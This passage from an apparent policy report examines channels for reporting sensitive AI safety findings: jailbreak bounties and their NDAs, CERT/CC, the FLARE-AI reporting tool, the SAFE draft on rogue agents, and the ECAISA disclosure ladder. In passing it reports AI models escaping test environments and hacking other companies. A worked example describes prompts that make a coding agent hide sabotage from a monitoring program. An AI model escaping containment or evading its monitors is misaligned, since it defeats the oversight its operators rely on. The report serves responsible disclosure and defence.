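The companies present this as a safety matter because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It is also a commercial matter, and US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Rivals evidently will share information when each expects to gain from it, but people familiar with the effort said it remained limited because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed.

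Besides its planned trial with other developers, the Forum wants to explore sharing with governments and to distribute tools too sensitive to release publicly. For now, an independent researcher's finding can reach the Forum's members only if one of them accepts it and passes it on.

### Reporting a jailbreak to the company

An outsider who finds a jailbreak therefore usually has to start with the company that made the model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and has reported jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Both know these programmes first-hand but would benefit from better terms for people like themselves, so the companies' published terms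 are a useful check on their account.

One paper found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties that pay people for finding jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign an NDA.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic gives participants free access to a model with its current safeguards and a set of harmful biology questions to try. Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one already fixed. The same rule covers the test questions, the safeguards, the models and the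 names of other participants.

Anthropic may indefinitely keep, share and publish whatever participants submit to its jailbreak bounty program, and it uses internal criteria to decide which jailbreaks earn a payment. OpenAI's terms are similar, and its NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A list of dangerous biology questions is hazardous in itself, and somebody could adapt an old jailbreak to get past a new safeguard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers private. They object to a permanent ban that covers even a general description of the work. They would let researchers warn governments and other affected companies first, then publish an outline once the company has fixed the problem or a reasonable time has passed.

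Warning other companies probably matters most, because universal jailbreaks often work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the current NDAs leave it unclear whether a participant may tell anyone except the first company. For example, a researcher might find a jailbreak that works on four companies' models and report it to only one of them under an NDA. If each of the other three has a 10% chance of discovering it in any given month (an invented figure), each will remain exposed for another ten months on average.

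The first company could warn the others itself, through the Frontier Model Forum if they are all members. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. This is consistent with the Forum's account, because its members exchange information confidentially. But a researcher who has signed an NDA has no way to know whether the company sent the warning.

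Strict terms may also deter researchers. When OpenAI opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks of its GPT-5.5 model, comments on the forum Hacker News were mostly critical, and one person with relevant skills wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum commenters aren't a representative sample, and nobody has counted how many capable researchers stay away. Those who stay away can publish their findings on social media, where criminals can use them before the company has a fix. Anthropic has warned that, without a legitimate and well-paid route, somebody may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

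### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic offers looser terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model. In 2026 access to the model was reportedly suspended on the US government's instructions, days after launch, because of an alleged jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks. Anthropic opened the reporting programme after restoring access. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

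Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains the difference between the two programmes, since Anthropic badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. The subject matter may also have played a part, because security researchers already have a tradition of publishing flaws after they are fixed, while a recipe for a pathogen can't be withdrawn once it is published.

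Anthropic also published a draft scale, developed with other companies, for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

On Anthropic's rating scale, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily an attacker could obtain it. This is reasonable, but researchers who keep quiet therefore make their findings look less urgent. Anthropic can raise the final rating above the calculated one but cannot lower it. The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. It would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate zero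 today because every security scanner detects it. A private channel that used such a scale would have to re-rate its contents regularly, and could release any that had fallen to zero.

### Companies without a route for jailbreaks

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go slightly too far, in Anthropic's case, when they conclude that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. But the policy is mainly for flaws in Anthropic's websites and computer systems, and it excludes adversarial testing of the models themselves. Someone who emails a jailbreak therefore can't be sure of the policy's main promises, which are an acknowledgement within three business days and no legal action against people who act in good faith.

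For the flaws it covers, the policy is close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Anthropic asks only to coordinate the timing of publication and promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws to other companies.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any reporting programmes they run, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Longpre and colleagues note that Google's AI programme accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines, but sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

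Google says it doesn't think such programmes are the right solution, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but can't describe the technique that produced it. Google doesn't promise to act on these reports. Even if Google is right that fixes take years, it would benefit from knowing which jailbreaks exist.

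SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly blacked-out evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply, and SpaceXAI doesn't seem to have commented publicly. The company may have read the report and fixed the problem, but he couldn't tell, nor could anyone who might have wanted to warn other developers.

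Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits makes companies reluctant to answer. A record showing that a company knew about a danger could later help somebody prove negligence, as legal scholars warned in 2024. The essay also cites OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though OpenAI later retreated. This shows that companies worry about liability, but not why one message went unanswered. A small team with a full inbox would explain that equally well.

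Gleave knows people at many of the companies, and FAR.AI tests models for them before release. He still found that companies dispute how serious a finding is, choose their own timetable for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

### The proposal for a jailbreak clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their NDAs, publish their criteria for judging jailbreaks, accept reports all year and share more with each other. In the longer term they propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that takes in reports, assesses them and passes them to everyone affected. Stanford CRFM recommended a central organisation of this kind in March 2025. Theirs would handle a report as follows:

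1. It checks the submitter's identity and agrees on limited confidentiality terms.
2. It grades the jailbreak against a standard that the companies helped to write, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
3. It tells every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix.
4. After the embargo, it helps the submitter publish with credit and pays a bounty from a fund that the companies provide.

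It would also publish figures for each model on how many jailbreaks people found, how serious they were and how long fixes took. The Frontier Model Forum's reports lack such figures.

The design would remove the worst feature of the bounties, which is that a single company can keep a finding quiet indefinitely. But the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models before anyone had fixed them, which would make it a very attractive target. Longpre and colleagues warn about this danger for any central collection of flaws. Companies would pay for the bounties and help write the grading standard, so the clearinghouse would need protection from their influence. Companies could also refuse to join. The identity check would exclude people who report only anonymously.

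An embargo also makes sense only if somebody can fix the flaw. Nobody can do that for open-weight models, so the clearinghouse would sometimes have to decide whether researchers should publish a technique at all.

The US government is setting up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" under the Treasury. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says it will coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and help distribute fixes. The executive order gave the agencies until 2 July 2026 to form it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The clearinghouse's listed tasks cover flaws in ordinary software, not ways of making an AI model misbehave.

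### CERT/CC and FLARE-AI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave modelled their clearinghouse on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Anyone can report a flaw in any company's product, anonymously if they wish. If the report holds up, the staff privately contact the affected companies, help them agree on a fix, and publish an advisory once the fix is out. The reporter can publish too. Until publication, only the staff and the affected companies, besides the reporter, need to know the details.

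CERT/CC now handles some AI flaws as well. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts review a report with Carnegie Mellon's AI security team and, if warranted, arrange disclosure to the developers and to other companies that build on the same model. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, a standard identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem. This helps because dozens of products may rely on one model, and their makers may not know that they share its weakness.

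CERT/CC accepts reports of vulnerabilities, and it isn't always clear whether a model's bad behaviour counts as one. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know that CERT/CC and similar bodies existed.

FLARE-AI, the open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, is meant to connect researchers with CERT/CC and other recipients. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.

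Otherwise, the person fills in six required fields, or up to 30 in all. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard machine-readable report, which the person can download anonymously. It doesn't keep a copy by default. The person can then choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases, and the tool suggests those whose systems seem affected. Reports sent to CERT/CC enter the same system it uses for software flaws.

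Longpre and colleagues' comparison of 12 reporting systems shows the need for a shared form. The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed some public disclosure, and eight worked with other organisations after receiving a report. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

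In July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers test early versions by filing reports about real flaws they had already found, then fixed the points that caused confusion. They did not measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes, leaving that to later research. There are no public figures on its use.

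FLARE-AI lets submitters control where a report goes, but not what happens to it there. Each recipient has its own rules about publishing and sharing, and the tool's design has no equivalent of the Forum's permitted uses. This works for a flaw that everyone wants fixed, but poorly for anything a recipient might prefer to exploit.

### Legal protection for people who report

Looking for a jailbreak usually means breaking a company's usage rules, since the point is to get answers the company forbids. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer use the main federal hacking law to charge security researchers who act in good faith. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others, said the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

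HackerOne drew up the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, described in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against researchers for authorised testing, and to support them if somebody else does. The company can show a banner on its HackerOne profile. The scheme covers research on safety and unexpected behaviour as well as ordinary security flaws.

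The scheme could make people more willing to report findings, though it doesn't carry the findings itself. Its main weakness is that each promise binds only the company that made it, so somebody testing one jailbreak on four companies' models needs four promises. It also doesn't cover NDAs, so a researcher protected from a lawsuit over the testing could still face one for disclosing the result. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. There seem to be no public figures on how many companies have adopted the scheme.

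### SAFE, a draft for AI accidents

Companies also need to learn from accidents in which an AI agent, a system that can act by itself, does something its operator didn't authorise. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of their test environments and hacked other companies. Hugging Face, one of the companies OpenAI's models hacked, then helped draft a proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat as the other drafters. All five belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which published the draft on 4 August.

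Under the draft, as described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers could all take part. Government agencies could observe but would have no control. Members would report cases in which an AI system:

- gets into or exploits somebody else's system without permission,
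- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

They would also report certain near misses. Whether the AI or its operator believed the target was only a simulation would make no difference, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

The draft sets these deadlines, with the customer notice coming from Cybersecurity Dive:

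| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on what has been fixed | 90 days |

The people running SAFE would read the confidential reports, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. Members would be expected to publish, subject to legal, security and investigative limits, whereas the bounties allow publication only with the company's consent.

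Reports of near misses may be the most useful. Muncaster quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other organisations running similar agents need to know about it. Krell also said that older reporting systems suit agents poorly because, when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no faulty code to repair or flaw to give a CVE number.

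SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but it lacks one of that system's main attractions. US aviation rules mostly bar the regulator from using those reports to punish the people who file them, whereas SAFE has no formal protection for a company that reports something damaging about itself. NVIDIA's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that organisations wanted to share. Their enthusiasm isn't strong evidence that they will report their own accidents, because SAFE is still a draft and doesn't yet require anything of them.

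In May, before SAFE appeared, the Frontier Model Forum warned that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports if they are set as though the cause were already known. SAFE partly avoids this by asking for only a first report within four business days. The Forum also warned that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to regulators, which is a more serious problem for a system without legal protection.

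Members would also have to preserve evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, permissions and login credentials. A small research group that tests agents might learn a lot from SAFE, but it would have to guard those records, since a thief could use them to repeat the attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, although their models caused the best-known incidents. In early September 2026, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. There is no public sign that SAFE has begun to accept reports.

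### Where an alignment idea would go

Porby's invented cases from 2022 are a good test of these channels because they all involve alignment research that might also help capabilities. The researcher with the training trick can't use the Frontier Model Forum, which accepts submissions only from members. The company programmes are for jailbreaks, and the trick doesn't break any safeguard. CERT/CC would find no faulty product for a company to fix, and SAFE would have no incident to investigate.

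FLARE-AI comes closest, because it accepts hazards, which Longpre and colleagues define as conditions that may lead to an incident. A cheap way to train stronger models arguably qualifies, but the tool would then offer to send it to AI developers, who are best placed to use it, and to databases that might publish it. The researcher would be better off asking Third Opinion for advice.

The researcher with the obscure topic has a question, and none of these channels exists to answer questions about other people's unpublished work.

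The employee at a technology giant has a slightly better chance of sharing a result if the company belongs to the Forum. Members have shared safety protocols, and safety research is one of the permitted uses. The result would still have to concern a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability. The company could share a finding that a common training method makes models easier to poison, but a better way to make models follow instructions would probably fall outside the agreement. In porby's story, the company also has little reason to share the result with rivals.

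These channels are a poor match for some safety research because they borrowed their method from coordinated disclosure, in which somebody tells the affected companies about a flaw privately and publishes later. That works because the companies want to fix the flaw, and the secret becomes much less dangerous once they have. An alignment idea that speeds up capabilities has no flaw to fix, so the coordinator has no way to tell when to end the embargo. The companies that would normally receive the report are also the ones that could do the harm.

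Adding a category for alignment methods to the Forum's agreement would be the smallest change, since the agreement already limits how recipients use information. However, the agreement would still exclude independent researchers, and the new category would raise the antitrust risk of rivals exchanging unpublished training methods.

The table sets the main kinds of sensitive finding against each channel's published rules. "Unclear" means that the rules could support either answer.

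| Finding | Frontier Model Forum | Company programmes | CERT/CC | FLARE-AI | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that helps with biological weapons | Yes, from members | Anthropic and OpenAI, under an NDA | Unclear | Yes | No, unless it leads to an incident |
| Jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks | Yes, from members | Anthropic, without an NDA, for Claude Fable 5 | Unclear | Yes | No, unless it leads to an incident |
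| Dangerous ability in a model | Yes, from members | No clear route | No | Yes, as a hazard | No, unless it leads to an incident |
| AI agent that breaks into another company's system | Yes, if it reveals a dangerous ability | No clear route | Only a software flaw that it used | Yes, as an incident | Yes |
| Weakness in a company's monitoring of its AI | Yes, from members | No clear route | Unclear | Yes | Only if it contributed to an incident or near miss |
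| Unpublished test questions | Some, among members | No | No | No | No |
| A company's release date or business plans | No | No | No | No | No |
| Report of a failed alignment project | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alignment idea that might help capabilities | Only if it concerns a flaw, threat or dangerous ability | No | No | Only by stretching "hazard", and developers might receive it | No |

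## Standards that separate projects could adopt

A policy like Conjecture's binds one organisation. If 20 projects wanted to exchange findings and each pair negotiated its own terms, they would need 190 agreements, and each project would have to keep track of 19 sets of rules. If all 20 signed the same text, they would need one agreement with 20 signatures.

Under a shared standard, each project still has to decide whether it trusts another to keep its promises, but it can decide once instead of for every finding. Both sides know in advance who may see a labelled finding, what they may do with it, how long the label lasts and who settles disputes. The Traffic Light Protocol covers only who may see it. No finished standard covers the rest for safety research, but projects could borrow from some existing drafts.

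### ECAISA's disclosure ladder

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contains the most detailed draft standard, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Its eight principles cover documenting and checking safety claims. Most concern ordinary research practice, such as registering a hypothesis before an experiment, reporting failures, and asking another team to try to break the result. The transparency principle allows exceptions for infohazards and trade secrets, and a private channel could reuse its rules for those exceptions.

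The rules start with a ladder of four levels:

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, tests, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the prompts, model weights or attack details that would help someone misuse the work, and with a recorded reason |
| L2, controlled access | The sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who want to repeat or attack the work, under agreed terms |
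| L3, delayed release | The fact that the material exists and the reason for holding it back, with the material to follow once the risk falls or defences exist |

Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods private but publish trial plans and side effects. Researchers can withhold material from a paper and still get full marks for transparency if they list what is missing, justify leaving it out, explain who can get access, and say when they will reconsider.

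L1 and L2 limit who sees the material and L3 limits when, but many findings need both kinds of limit. The ladder also has no level for findings whose existence should be kept secret, which Conjecture's secret level covers.

### Who decides, and how others can object

Under ECAISA, a committee reviews each restriction. It has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the subject is proprietary, a company may use its internal safety team in place of the outside expert, but it must still name an external reviewer when the paper claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure. For claims that people will use to justify releasing a model, the code requires a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical research on people.

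The committee completes and signs a template with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible that is and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, pooling the results or controlled access would reduce the harm.
4. Which level of the ladder applies.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering.

Under Navaie's default, a missing part of the form is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. Conjecture's policy has the opposite default, so a doubtful project starts out secret. Navaie's default suits claims that governments or companies may rely on, because they need to see the evidence. It is risky for a training trick, because an incomplete form doesn't make the trick safer to share. A channel could compromise by holding the finding for two weeks while the group finishes the form.

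The committee then publishes a log entry with the level, the review date, the categories of material withheld and the names of the people who signed. Anyone can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. An objection leads to a second review by a new committee, at least half of whose members must have had no part in the original decision.

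Naming the reviewers gives them a reason to be careful and gives objectors someone to argue with. However, someone trying to steal the research could use the names to decide whose email to break into. Each extra reviewer makes a leak slightly more likely. The more serious objection is to the log itself, because some findings become more dangerous once other people know they exist.

### The ladder applied to one finding

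Suppose five researchers build a program that reads code written by AI agents and flags sabotage. It catches most of the sabotage they plant. But they also find 40 prompts that lead an agent to hide its sabotage from the program, and half of those prompts also work against commercial checkers from three companies. The researchers want to publish the program and claim that it makes deceptive AI agents less dangerous.

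ECAISA calls this a safety claim, so the group needs an outside team to repeat or attack the work, and the committee needs a named external reviewer. Its template might read:

| Part | The group's answer |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Anyone who can give instructions to a coding agent could use the prompts to slip a hidden weakness past the three commercial checkers |
| Plausibility and harm | Likely, because using the prompts takes no skill. Customers of the three companies would be exposed until the checkers improve |
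| Ways to reduce the harm | Leave the prompts out of the paper and describe the problem in general terms |
| Level | L0 for the program, L1 for the paper, and L2 for the prompts, which go to the three companies and one outside team |
| Reconsider | When all three companies have updated their checkers, or after six months |

The group would write in the public log that it has withheld test prompts at L2 and will review the decision in six months, and would list three names. This entry would give an attacker little help, since anyone who has read the paper already knows that the program can be fooled.

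After six months, two companies have updated their checkers and the third has never replied. A researcher who wants the prompts objects that the restriction has lasted too long, and a new committee with at least two new members takes the case. The template doesn't cover how the committee should weigh one slow company's customers against everyone who could use the prompts to build better checkers. If the group had written only "when all three companies have updated", the silent company could have kept the prompts private indefinitely, so a condition should always come with a date.

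The ladder works here because the danger has a fix. The training trick from porby's story has no fix, so the committee would have no obvious condition to write down. If the group announced that it was withholding a cheap way to train stronger models, rivals would also learn that such a method exists and whom to approach. The template includes a question about who could misuse the material, but the main worry is that an ordinary developer would use it as intended.

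### What the trials of the code show

Navaie tested the scoring system that accompanies the code on eight well-known papers, giving each a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. One person did most of the scoring. A second person scored three of the papers, and the two agreed on 20 of 24 scores (83%).

Two people can agree often by luck, especially if most papers get the same score. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* with the agreement *p<sub>e</sub>* that chance would produce:

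κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Navaie used a version that counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement, and got 0.79. That is high, but it is based on only 24 scores. Even if the scores were independent, 20 matches out of 24 would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 64% to 93%. They aren't independent, because each paper supplied eight of them. Navaie presents the result only as a sign that somebody else can use the scoring system.

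The scores also don't fully match Navaie's statement that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. Its published averages are 0 for the two papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), 0.75 for the four on learning from human preferences, and 1 for the other two.

In a separate pilot, one person checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Nine papers had a real discussion of their limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. If none of *n* papers has a practice, the upper limit of the 95% range that Navaie uses is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), or 28% for ten papers. The pilot therefore suggests that independent checking is uncommon but can't show whether it is rare or absent. The full study will have two coders and at least 30 papers.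 If it found no independent checks in 30 papers, the limit would fall to 11%. These ranges assume that the sample is random and every paper is coded correctly.

Neither trial tested the parts of the code that matter most to a private channel. The eight audited papers all appeared before the code did, so none could have used its committee, template or log. Nobody has measured whether such a committee makes better decisions than a single careful researcher, or how long it takes to decide. Navaie proposes later stages that would compare projects using the code with projects that don't, and says that until then the code is a proposal, not a validated intervention.

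### The cost of going first

Like Conjecture before it, a laboratory that adopts ECAISA alone pays the costs at once. It has to document its work, pay for hostile checks and wait for committees while its competitors carry on as before. Navaie suggests three ways to change this:

- **Publication venues** could refuse papers that make important safety claims without the required evidence. Medical journals have done something similar with their reporting rules for clinical trials.
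- **Funders** could set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, so that no laboratory has to pay for checks on its rivals.
- **Regulators and buyers** could write the requirements into codes of practice, international standards and purchasing rules, which would turn compliance into a selling point.

Navaie would begin with venues and funders, because regulation is too slow. For private sharing, funders look more promising than venues or buyers of AI products. A venue can't set rules for findings that are never submitted to it, and buyers have no reason to care how a small volunteer project labels its notes. But most small safety projects depend on a few funders, who could ask every grantee to sign the same short text. Projects would then join at about the same time, so none would have to go first.

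The funders would also have to pay for the extra work. Navaie recommends money for replication, shared testing tools and help with preparing files for release, and warns that the code could otherwise favour large organisations, which already have the staff, computing power and access to models.

### Review boards and the rediscovery rule

About three years before ECAISA, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed how biology, nuclear research and computer security handle dangerous knowledge and made three proposals for AI companies.

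The first standard is a review board with at least one member each from a company's technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would skim every planned publication, approve most and study the rest. OpenAI listed only 18 publications for 2022, so Wasil and colleagues expected a company's board to review between three and ten decisions in full. It would advise publishing, not publishing or publishing in part, perhaps within two weeks. All its members would be employees, and Wasil and colleagues concede that they might fear retaliation for opposing something their bosses wanted to publish. Navaie's outside reviewers have less reason to fear retaliation, but they don't know the company's work as well.

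The paper also proposes a questionnaire for researchers to complete before a major release. It includes questions missing from Navaie's template, such as whether the work would speed up the race to build powerful AI, how it would affect the least cautious developers, and whether a rival's release of the same work would push the researchers to move faster. Those questions fit the training trick much better than a question about misuse. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that, as with most forms, people may fill it in to justify a decision they have already made.

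The remaining proposal is the most useful for private channels. Under it, researchers write up a dangerous finding, give the paper a verifiable date, and store it in an encrypted private repository with a short statement of why they aren't publishing it. They publish it when another team publishes the same finding or a similar enough one. If nobody does so within a set time, the researchers may choose to publish anyway.

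This gives the training trick the release condition it lacks on Navaie's ladder. Once somebody else has published the method, keeping it secret protects almost nobody. But a rival company that rediscovers the trick will probably keep it secret too, so the condition may never be met, and the group still needs a date for reconsidering. Somebody also has to judge what counts as similar enough. Wasil and colleagues point out that two teams publishing in quick succession would probably split the citations and press coverage, costing the first discoverer some of the credit.

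### Earning credit without publishing

The private repository is meant to protect that credit, because researchers who withhold a finding want to be able to prove later that they had it. Wasil and colleagues describe how Robert Hooke solved this problem in the seventeenth century. He published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv* and later revealed that they spelled "ut tensio, sic vis", Latin for "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs. Anyone could check the solution by sorting its letters. Wasil and colleagues give the phrase as "Ut Pondus sic Tensio", which can't be right because the anagram has no *p* or *d*.

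The modern version uses a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string. The researcher calculates:

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the document, *r* is a long random number of fixed length, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and H is the hash function. The researcher publishes *c* somewhere with a date that other people trust, such as a public forum, and keeps *r* and *m* private. When it is safe to publish, the researcher reveals both, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it gives *c*.

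The random number *r* prevents a rival from guessing the document's contents from its hash. Without *r*, if the document were one sentence naming a training method and a setting, a rival could hash every plausible sentence until one matched. An ordinary graphics card can try billions a second. Putting 32 random bytes in front of the document makes this search infeasible. The researcher must store *r* and the exact file safely, because the proof requires both.

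A successful check proves that whoever produced *c* had that exact document on or before the date when *c* appeared. It leaves a lot unproved:

- The result may be wrong, since a hash of a mistaken paper works just as well.
- The person may not have made the discovery, because a thief can hash a stolen document.
- Somebody else may have had the idea earlier and published no hash.
- The person may have made many guesses. Someone who publishes 100 hashes, each of a different prediction, can reveal the one that came true and never mention the other 99.

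The last problem has become worse now that a language model can write 100 plausible research notes in an afternoon. A project can reduce it by numbering its hashes in one public list and promising to reveal them all eventually. Putting the authors' names inside the document also helps by stopping somebody else from reposting the same hash and later claiming the paper.

A hash protects a researcher's claim to have been early, but a hiring committee that can't read the work also needs someone trustworthy to vouch for it. An outside reviewer could sign a letter stating that they have read the document with a given hash and consider it careful work. The committee would rely on the reviewer's reputation, as it does with any reference. This would give a private submission some of the career value that Leventov thought academics would miss.

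Hashes could also help with disputes over independent discovery, which worried porby and complicate contracts. A member could hash their own notes before opening someone else's submission, and reveal the notes only if accused of copying.

### Plans from industry

Larger organisations are working on shared rules too, mostly for themselves. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for their opinions on what would do most for AI security. Respondents ranked building trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, and sixth in value for money. These systems would serve AI companies, the wider industry and governments, much like the centres through which banks and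 airlines already exchange warnings. The paper also calls for common terminology across the field. Small projects would probably first notice the idea ranked top for value for money, a free and carefully chosen collection of security tools and guidance.

The most ambitious plan is the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight and then decided to set up their own body (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to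 join that authority, and a government agency supervises it, but SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises reporting by The Information, gives the fullest account of SAFA's intended work. SAFA would set benchmarks for safety commitments, help with tests, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors.

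The planners had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre. They were discussing possible leaders, including the former White House advisers Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. They were also discussing METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser. They had not yet approached everyone they were considering.

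Events since then have made SAFA's role less certain. The White House accord of 29 September commits its six signatories, which include Meta and NVIDIA, to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) reports that a White House task force later gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors. These developers will therefore probably choose auditors before SAFA can accredit any. Three bills before Congress would also create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, and this regulator might replace SAFA or give its standards legal force. By early December the three companies had apparently not announced a launch.

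A small project probably couldn't join SAFA, at least at first. The membership rules were undecided in September, but the plans concern companies that build the most advanced models. Even Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to take part in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors. A team of five researchers would be more likely to deal with SAFA as evaluators who need its accreditation, which could be expensive. If SAFA publishes its rules for reporting incidents, a small project could copy them, much as it could copy the draft deadlines in SAFE. The plans don't cover unpublished research ideas.

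### A short standard for small projects

None of these drafts suits five people with a few sensitive findings. ECAISA requires a committee for each restriction, Conjecture's policy relies on an employer who can dismiss people who break it, and the industry plans are for companies. The following text is an untested suggestion that combines the parts a small group could manage.

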